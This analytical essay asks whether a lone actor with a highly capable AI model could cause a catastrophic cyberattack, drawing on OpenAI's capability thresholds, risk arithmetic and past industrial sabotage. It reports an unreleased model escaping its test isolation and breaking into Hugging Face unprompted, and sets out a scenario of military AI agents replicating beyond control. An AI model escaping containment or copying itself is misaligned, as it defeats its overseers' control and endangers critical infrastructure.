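# Could one person with an AI model cause a catastrophe by cyberattack? Military and industrial systems, and the case for defensive use

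## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities they consider dangerous and commit to precautions once a model acquires them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote its first in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), warns that a model that could find and carry out exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a flaw) for all software could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems". A unilateral actor is one person or small group able to act without anyone else's help or consent.

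The warning applies to Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level for the first time. OpenAI released the model two days later. It had prepared the release with two dangers in mind: a malicious person using the model, and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The claim about unilateral actors concerns the first danger.

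### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. Suppose a website lets visitors upload photographs but does not check that the files are photographs. If an intruder can upload a program instead, and the website's computer runs it, the missing check is a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate achievements, because a flaw that crashes a program does not necessarily give an attacker control of it.

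The flaw is a zero-day if the company that made the website's software does not know about it. No patch exists for even a diligent owner to install. Once somebody discloses the flaw, it becomes an N-day, which stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

An attacker often needs more than one flaw, because modern products have several layers of protection. Taking over a laptop through its web browser, for example, may require one flaw to run code inside the browser, a second to get out of the sandbox (the sealed compartment where the browser handles web pages) and a third to gain an administrator's rights. The three exploits joined together form an exploit chain. A hardened target is a system with current patches and several such layers. In an end-to-end attack, one system carries out every stage, from choosing a way in to producing the final effect.

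### The two thresholds

With those terms the two levels in OpenAI's framework can stand side by side.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Either find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, using tools but no human help; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets |
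| The danger OpenAI sees | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Catastrophe from unilateral actors, and novel operations that defenders cannot predict |
| What OpenAI commits itself to | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |

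A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions to reach that level. High is meant for models that make known routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical for models that open a route with no ready precedent.

The border between High and Critical is less clear than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) explained High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits that can be used remotely against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. Much of this could also describe Critical. The remaining differences are breadth (Critical means many systems, while High might mean a few) and independence from human guidance. Anyone worried mainly about help with industrial intrusions would find it already included in High, the level OpenAI first assigned to a released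 model in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the Astra finding in plain language, following the first Critical condition. It states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The expert-led tests behind that finding used a browser and an operating system. They are good evidence about similar software, but they do not establish that the model can stop a refinery.

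### "Many" systems and "all" software

In the framework, OpenAI set the threshold at "many" hardened systems, but the danger it linked to that threshold is exploits for "all software".

The threshold and the danger matched in the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A Critical model had to find zero-days "across all software projects", and OpenAI wrote that exploits for all software "would lead to catastrophe". In 2025 the company lowered the threshold to "many" and softened "would" to "could", but kept "all software" in its description of the danger. The threshold dropped substantially. In 2023 a model that could, unaided, produce demonstration exploits of high value against hardened targets counted only as High, and the 2025 description of Critical comes close to that. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework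 dates from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were theoretical. That may be enough to explain the mismatch.

A model that meets the Critical threshold may break into many browsers and phones but fail against the controller that opens a particular dam's gates, because meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that this controller is among the "many". An attacker also doesn't need to break into "all software", only to get through the handful of products that protect one target, and if the owner has left old flaws unpatched, an N-day may be enough. Whether a model is capable enough for a catastrophe therefore depends on the target, and a model that falls well short of "all" could be, while one that comfortably meets the threshold could still not be.

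### How much harm counts

OpenAI lists the warning under severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deliberately set this threshold high, and says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

Other documents use lower bars, so the word "catastrophic" is unclear without a figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with legal requirements in view, cautions that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports the legal document's bar as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. An attack that destroyed $2 billion of property would clear that bar but fall short of the Preparedness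 Framework's by a factor of roughly a hundred. OpenAI uses the term loosely even in its safety work on Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, includes among its "catastrophic-risk scenarios" an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could be a small fraction of the threshold for severe harm.

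Severity is one of five criteria that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it with formal thresholds:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to the severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the path could end in harm above the bar just given.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
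- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, so it holds that cyberattacks meet all five criteria. The "net new" criterion is fairly easy to meet, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. A blackout that a state's military hackers could already have caused in 2021 is net new if a lone person can cause it now. The claim about unilateral actors depends on this part of the definition. The last criterion is also fairly easy to meet, since a power cut is felt at once even if engineers restore the supply the same evening.

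Measurability is harder to establish. A benchmark can count the browser flaws that a model turns into exploits. But that count tracks the potential for thousands of deaths only if every step between a browser exploit and those deaths would also succeed, and a test of exploit-writing examines none of those steps.

### The rule to halt

OpenAI committed that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the rule in April 2025. It wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

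On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused activities with the model that did not yet meet tighter security requirements and let the others continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, still described the revision of the framework as work to come. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the revision to the suspicion about Astra and to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

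This was a partial pause, and whether it complied with the rule is open to argument. OpenAI formally found Astra to be Critical only on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. On a literal reading of the rule, there was little left to halt by then. Yet the framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI merely forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and in August the company was still moving work on Astra into environments that met its new requirements. Late in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper added that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice.

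### From computers to machinery

Hacking an industrial system takes more than breaking into a computer. An industrial control system is the set of computers and networks that run a physical process. In a waterworks, it consists of the plant's controllers, the screens on which operators watch them, and the network that joins the two. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches industrial machinery. For example, it reads the water level in a tank and starts a pump when the level drops.

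Engineers use a wider term, operational technology (OT), for all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. They contrast it with information technology (IT), which covers office systems such as email, payroll and customer accounts. An intruder who reads all of the waterworks' email has compromised its IT, but not the OT that runs its pumps.

Many dangerous processes also have a safety system, separate equipment that shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits. In a chemical plant, it might cut off a boiler's fuel once the pressure passes a set value, whatever the ordinary controllers command. An attacker who takes over the controllers and raises the pressure may therefore cause only a shutdown, which costs the owner money. To cause an explosion, they would also have to defeat the safety system.

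OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards against scenarios that include industrial disruption, the financial intrusion, and an exploit that spreads by itself from machine to machine through a widely used system. None of these three mentions weapons or military networks, although "military" comes first in the framework's warning.

### Five links

A lone attacker can cause a catastrophe with an AI model only if five things are true of the same attack, so such an attack can be no more likely than the least likely of the five.

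1. The model can find and use the flaws. The evidence comes from tests: benchmarks, trials against real products, and attacks inside a cyber range, which is an isolated copy of a network built for practising or testing attacks. The Critical threshold measures this link and, directly at least, no other.

2. A malicious person can get the model to do it. Developers train models to refuse, monitor how people use them, and keep some cyber capabilities for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. None of this binds someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and operate outside its maker's control. Attempts to get past safeguards bear on this link, and so do recorded cases of criminals and spies using AI.

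3. The intrusion reaches machinery or weapons. Past attacks on industrial plants show what the step from office network to equipment has required, audits of military systems show how exposed those are, and a smaller body of tests has set AI models against industrial equipment.

4. The effect is large enough. Here the evidence is the damage that past attacks did and the estimates that analysts have made of worse ones, both of which need comparing with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

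5. Defenders cannot stop the attack or repair the damage in time. The evidence is how quickly owners have patched flaws, noticed intruders and restored service, and how far the same AI models speed them up. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. If that is right, an answer to this part of the question that holds in 2026 may not hold for long.

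## The theoretical argument that one actor could be enough

OpenAI's framework states the danger from unilateral actors in a sentence or two and gives no argument for it. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

1. A highly destructive cyberattack has so far needed rare skill, a team, a lot of time, and secrecy.
2. A model that carries out every stage of an attack supplies the skill, does the team's work, shortens the time, and leaves fewer people who could give the plan away.
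3. Many more people are therefore able to attack.
4. One successful attack is enough, so the risk depends on the most reckless person who is able to attack, whatever everyone else decides.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier, writing with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, defends something close to premise 2. They argue that AI can "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities". They say an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it can't beat the best human hackers at everything. Attackers who once had to prepare months ahead could also look for new flaws during an operation. Schneier and his co-authors acknowledge that attacks may not develop as they fear.

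A planner who can use a model instead of a team saves labour and also avoids having to recruit people who might refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan needs five specialists and that one specialist in a hundred would agree to join. The planner would have to approach about 500 people, and the 495 or so who refused would then know something about the plan. A model removes this obstacle, unless its developer has successfully trained it to refuse as well.

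### Many actors, small chances

Let *N* be the number of people able to attack, and *p* the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If they all act independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, each able person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, stays fixed at an invented 1 in 100,000, the overall risk still rises with the number of able people. The yearly risk is about 1% with 1,000 such people and 63% with 100,000. With 10 million, a catastrophe is nearly certain.

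The formula treats *p* as the same for everyone, which is false. If each person has a different chance, the risk is one minus the product of everybody's chances of *not* causing a catastrophe. Suppose that, of 1,000 able people, 999 have a chance of 1 in 100,000 and one has a chance of 1 in 2. The total risk is about 50.5%, and the 999 account for only half a percentage point. In this sense, the most reckless person sets the risk. A raw count of users can therefore be a poor measure of risk, because nine million extra people who would never attack anything add nothing to it.

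The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because attackers face the same defences. Suppose that every target dangerous enough to matter relies on the same kind of safety equipment, and that there is a 90% chance that no software can override it, in which case every attempt fails. Then the risk cannot exceed 10%, however large *N* is. Dependence can also make things worse, for example when one success inspires imitators.

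Most disagreements about the argument concern one of these terms. The table starts from the invented case of 10 million able people and a *p* of 1 in 100,000, and changes one thing at a time.

| Objection | What it changes | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nearly 100% |
| Access controls keep almost everyone away from capable models | *N* falls to 10,000 | About 10% |
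| Hardly anyone wants mass destruction | *p* falls a thousandfold | About 10% |
| Defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would have succeeded | *p* falls a hundredfold | 63% |
| A common defence has a 90% chance of stopping everybody | Independence fails | About 10% |
| No cyberattack can do that much damage | *p* is zero | Zero |
| Nobody has a sound basis for estimating *p* | *p* has no usable value | No answer |

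These numbers show how demanding defence becomes if *N* is in the millions, since a defence that stops 99% of otherwise successful attacks would still leave a catastrophe more likely than not. They are not an estimate of the real risk.

### "Easy nukes"

This argument predates capable AI hackers. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

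Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to explain why. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, or glass, but sooner or later the method would become known. Some small fraction of people would then use it, out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion, or "just to see what would happen". In this scenario, hundreds of people who each destroyed one city would together destroy civilisation.

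Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless societies leave their present condition, in which police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, global governance is weak, and people have a wide range of motives. He leaves open whether this hypothesis is true.

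The easier an attack is to carry out, the less damage each one has to do for the total to be catastrophic. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. For cyberattacks, a catastrophic total could come from one enormous attack or from a hundred that each cause $2 billion in losses. OpenAI's phrase about unilateral actors suggests the single enormous attack, while a growing volume of familiar attacks fits the danger it associates with its High capability threshold.

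The analogy is weak because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much higher than OpenAI's for severe harm. Bostrom requires the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. OpenAI's threshold starts at thousands of deaths. A cyberattack could far exceed OpenAI's threshold and still fall far short of Bostrom's.

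Software flaws can also be patched, unlike the laws of physics. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, and a patch can provide that protection, at least where owners install it. The maker of a battery cannot see how it is used, whereas a company that hosts a model can watch what people do with it and cut them off. The company has no such control over copies of a model whose weights have been released or stolen. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure, along with military and industrial systems, among the targets of a unilateral actor. A thief who copied the model's parameters from that infrastructure could pass them on, which would raise *N*.

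### Well-meaning people who misjudge

A different argument uses the same formula with a different *p*. In Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), nobody is malicious. Several agents can each take some action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it does more good than harm. Write *V* for the action's true value. Each agent estimates *V* with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly goes ahead is

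*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a single agent errs about 16% of the time. Among four agents, the chance that at least one errs is about 50%.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. The group's average estimate may be very accurate, but the person with the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest estimate tends to rise as more people make one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

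The unilateralist's curse applies to a developer deciding whether to release a model, not to a malicious attacker, who wants the harm and has misjudged nothing. If nine companies hold back a dangerous model and a tenth releases its own version because it thinks that version is safe enough, everyone is exposed to the risk. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) makes a related argument about Anthropic's model Mythos, saying that its creators' internal judgement should not be the only control on a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws, "however well intentioned" those creators are.

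The curse also fits careless testing, though less closely. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their cyber abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's decision was well meant and went wrong, but it would be a true case of the curse only if other developers had considered such a test and declined to run it, which OpenAI's account does not establish.

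Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can pool their information, vote, defer to existing law, or demand a larger margin before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for two agents is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the problem affects only agents who ignore their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues largely concede this in their 2016 paper, but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation in practice.

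"The Unilateralist's Curse" also addresses the worry that conformity would have silenced useful mavericks, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Its answer is partly that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and partly that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of boldness helped. The principle of conformity can't restrain malicious actors, because only people who are trying to do good would follow it.

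### "Much" software and "all" software

If an attacker can break much of the world's software but not all of it, a defender such as a hospital can replace a compromised product with one the attacker cannot break. Defenders lose this option if the attacker can break all software.

Suppose a service has three independent systems, any of which can keep it running. If an attacker has a 50% chance of being able to break each one, the chance of breaking all three is 12.5%. If the chance for each is 90%, it rises to 73%. (These numbers are also invented.) Using different systems therefore gives some protection unless the attacker is certain to be able to break every one, in which case adding more would make no difference.

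Real systems are seldom independent, because products from different companies often contain the same components. One flaw in a shared component can expose every product that contains it. Security experts had a heated debate about this in 2003. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by its figures made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Schneier was one of the report's seven authors. The trade association that published it had already campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings.

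Geer and colleagues saw two ways for a cyberattack to threaten a whole society. The target could be unique and indispensable, like air traffic control, in which case society can concentrate its defences there. Or the attack could cascade, with every infected machine infecting others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws as the last. A backup protects against random faults but not against a cascade, since the same attack can reach the backup. They recommended a more diverse mix of computer systems, just as farmers plant more than one crop.

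In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity has drawbacks. Airlines standardise their fleets, he said, because that makes purchasing, operation and maintenance cheaper, even though a design defect could then ground every aircraft. He added that a business with several computing platforms would have to write its own applications for each and manage the extra complexity. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory". Daniel Geer lost his job over the report. According to eWeek (2006), he still insisted three years later that the risk was the same.

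Aucsmith's reply explains why monocultures persist, but it does less to show that they are safe. Geer's remedy, diversity, suits a worm that carries a few ready-made exploits, but it would do less against a model that can write a new exploit for whatever software it encounters. If a model could do this for "all software", diversity would do nothing, and the only fallback would be something other than software, such as a valve that a person can turn by hand. OpenAI's finding on Astra doesn't go that far, so diversity should still help against that model.

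### Autonomous military agents

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, give the most detailed argument for how AI hacking could become catastrophic. Their 2025 paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, is about AI agents that states would build as weapons to plan and carry out cyber operations with no human involved.

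They first considered whether such an attack is feasible. A standard model divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the final effect, and they found AI tools that could do each of the first six with little or no human help. In 2025, AI was weakest at deciding on its own how to achieve the attack's goal and at combining the stages. They considered closing these gaps much easier than building a superintelligence.

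They then argue that two motives push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly. States can coerce others by threatening their electricity, fuel and water, so military agents would probably have such targets from the start. A small state might also want a system that retaliates automatically, even after an enemy has destroyed its leadership.

The most distinctive step in the argument concerns loss of control. A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a rogue software agent could copy itself across the world's networks and replace lost copies, and defenders could never be sure they had found them all. The catastrophe Dubber and Lazar describe is therefore mainly a weapons accident that perhaps nobody intended.

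Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- Autonomous systems are too brittle. They reply that computer networks are an unusually legible environment, because data travels in well-specified formats. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 had no ability to adapt and still did more than $14 billion of damage. (That is a great deal of money, but it remains far below hundreds of billions.)
- Defenders would notice such large programs copying themselves. They point to several past breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection, and argue that an agent could install itself in full only where it found room to hide.
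- States could ban the weapons. They reply that cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, that verification fails because revealing an exploit destroys its value, and that code leaks. Once someone had leaked the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, criminals soon had them too.

They acknowledge that running one large model in pieces on scattered machines is slow and needs a lot of bandwidth, and they estimate that a workable version lagged the technology of 2025 by a few years.

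The states' motives don't apply to one person, who has no enemy government to coerce and no need to retaliate after death. An extortionist generally wants the victim to stay in business long enough to pay. The argument about feasibility applies better. Dubber and Lazar assume a well-resourced builder who joins specialised modules together, but a single model that does every stage would spare its user that work. They also think it plausible that a non-state group could eventually build such an agent itself, and they warn governments against giving one to proxy groups.

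The argument about replication applies only partly to an individual. Someone who rents access to a model on a company's servers cannot copy it, but someone with an open-weight or stolen model can, if they find enough computing power. Where copying is possible, the chance of losing control of the model increases the risk from individuals, because a catastrophe no longer requires someone who wants one. A reckless criminal would be enough, and there are surely more reckless criminals than people who hope to kill thousands.

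### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known general reply to such arguments. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the world gradually as people learned to use them.

Slow adoption alone doesn't answer the many-actors argument, because an attacker can cause harm without going through organisational adoption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up for the institute, makes this point and bases its case about misuse on other claims.

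Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong outside the model. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm lies in how the attacker combines many innocent-looking steps. Training models to refuse will therefore either block useful work or fail against a determined adversary. They would rather strengthen what attackers have to get through, such as email filters, browsers and operating systems. In terms of the formula, they would try to reduce *p* instead of keeping *N* small. They add that AI helps defenders find flaws first, which bears on the separate question of the balance between attack and defence.

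They also object to the arithmetic. A sound probability comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. They see neither for AI risks, and point out that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to putting a figure on *p*. It is a weaker objection to the claim that risk rises with the number of people able to attack, which holds for any *p* above zero as long as the newcomers include some who might do so. An unknown *p* is also no reason to assume that *p* is small.

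Their third claim is that restricting who gets powerful AI ("nonproliferation") is both hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. They estimated in 2026 that open-weight models and widespread paid access put the public at most a few months behind the frontier. A policy that depends on scarcity fails all at once when a model leaks. It also concentrates the market, so many applications depend on the same few models and inherit the same flaws. They cite the Windows worms as a warning of this danger. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover.

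Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the automated tools that for years have searched software for flaws on a superhuman scale. Anyone could download them, and defenders came to rely on them. The comparison is imperfect because such a tool typically finds a flaw but leaves the hard work of exploiting it to an expert, and a Critical model would remove the need for that expertise. They also recall that in the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. That example supports both sides of the argument, since individuals gained a startling power to disrupt the internet, but the internet survived. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the AI transition to be rough as well, with power grids and hospitals among the systems at risk.

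Another LessWrong essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that their policy conclusions may be right but calls the reasoning a non sequitur, because a technology may have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier ones. The 2025 essay also explicitly leaves military AI aside, so it is not a direct answer to Dubber and Lazar.

### Rare motives, deterrence and detection

Very few people both want mass destruction and are competent enough to cause it. Bostrom agrees that only someone with quite unusual values would blow up a city at great personal sacrifice. He also observes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. Lack of capability held back at least these groups, and no non-state group is believed to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

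Catastrophic attackers are rare today because few people have both the motive and the skill. A model that supplies the skill leaves only the motive rare, so the rarity of attackers today is less reassuring. If one person in a million had the motive, there would be a 0.1% chance that a group of 1,000 skilled hackers included such a person, but ten million users of the model would include about ten.

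Much then depends on how much competence the model supplies. Its user may still have to choose an important target, get past the model's refusals, keep going after failures, and resist the urge to boast. A model that met the second Critical condition would need only a broad goal and would do much of this itself. Astra's published finding concerns the first condition, which leaves more of the work to the attacker.

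Deterrence lowers *p* for people who have something to lose. It can work on criminals, who want to enjoy their money, and on states, which fear retaliation. It works much less well on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members are by definition willing to suffer serious harm themselves. A lone attacker might also hope to stay anonymous, though police can arrest an individual far more easily than they can arrest members of a foreign intelligence service.

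An attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to detect it, whatever the attacker wants. If each of ten steps carried an independent 20% risk of discovery (these numbers are also invented), only about one attack in nine would escape notice to the end. Faster attacks reduce this advantage, because an alarm helps only if someone responds before the damage is done. The unnoticed thefts that Dubber and Lazar cite suggest that 20% may be too high, although stealing data quietly is easier than disrupting machinery that operators watch all day.

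## What past attacks on industrial systems required and achieved

Only a handful of cyberattacks are publicly known to have disrupted industrial machinery. No investigator has found that any of the attacks described here depended on a capable AI model, so they show what such sabotage required when people had to supply the expertise. Investigators attribute nearly all of them to governments. The most costly attack caused roughly $10 billion in damage, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and none killed anywhere near thousands of people.

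### Power cuts in Ukraine, sabotage in Poland

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. According to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry, this was the first blackout publicly acknowledged as the work of hackers.

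The attackers got into the companies' office networks with infected email attachments, stole passwords there, and used them to enter the control networks. They then operated the breakers through the companies' own control software. E-ISAC observed no exploit code in the incident. The ability to find zero-days, which the first of OpenAI's two Critical conditions measures, would have added little to this attack. The attackers may have spent six months or more inside the networks. E-ISAC considered this long reconnaissance and the synchronised attack that followed more impressive than any of their tools.

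Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power came back within one to six hours, but the computer systems took months to recover fully, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026). E-ISAC rated the impact on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers.

A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation north of Kyiv. This time purpose-built malware called Industroyer sent the switching commands itself, cutting about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. The industrial security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would break when engineers restored the power, but that errors in their code prevented this. US prosecutors attribute both blackouts to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.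 They charged six of its officers in 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*), but no court has tried the case.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, had many more targets and achieved less. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Even if all of them had stopped, the national grid would have stayed stable. At a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers released software to wipe the computers' disks, but a security program detected and blocked it. Someone had first entered that plant's network in the spring, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it was the same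 group.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers had reached it from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile-data network, and studied the plant for a week. They then stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began repairs about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and reloaded the controllers from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the plant was undergoing maintenance at the time, and its managers at first blamed the failure on a contractor's mistake.

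### Attempts to break machinery

Operators can end a blackout like those in Ukraine by closing the breakers, but they have to replace machinery that an attack has broken. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. In a case history of the worm, Morton describes it as the centrepiece of a wider American campaign code-named Olympic Games.

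The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. The *New York Times* reported that the planners had also tested it on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Outside experts estimated that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months.

The 2017 Triton attack was potentially more lethal because it targeted a safety system. The victim was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, and unnamed accomplices wanted the safety equipment to stop protecting the plant while appearing to work normally. An attacker who then pushed the process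 beyond its limits could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

Instead, the malware caused faults, and the safety equipment shut the plant down automatically, once in June and again in August. After the June shutdown, specialists from Schneider Electric, the equipment's maker, examined a controller and found nothing very unusual. E&E News, which covers the energy industry, reported that the second shutdown lasted more than a week. It also found that the attackers had used a zero-day in the safety controller and had tailored their tool to the exact model and software version at the plant. The security company FireEye thought entire teams at the institute might have been involved. SecurityWeek reported that the group had been active since at least 2014.

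E&E News compares the worst possible outcome at Petro Rabigh with the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. A disaster of that size would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the possible death toll depends heavily on the plant. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, which involved no hackers, killed thousands.

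### Controllers within easy reach

The most recent campaign required the least access. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes attacks since at least March 2026 on local governments, water utilities and energy firms. The victims had left their PLCs reachable from the internet. The attackers connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software and did not have to get through an office network first.

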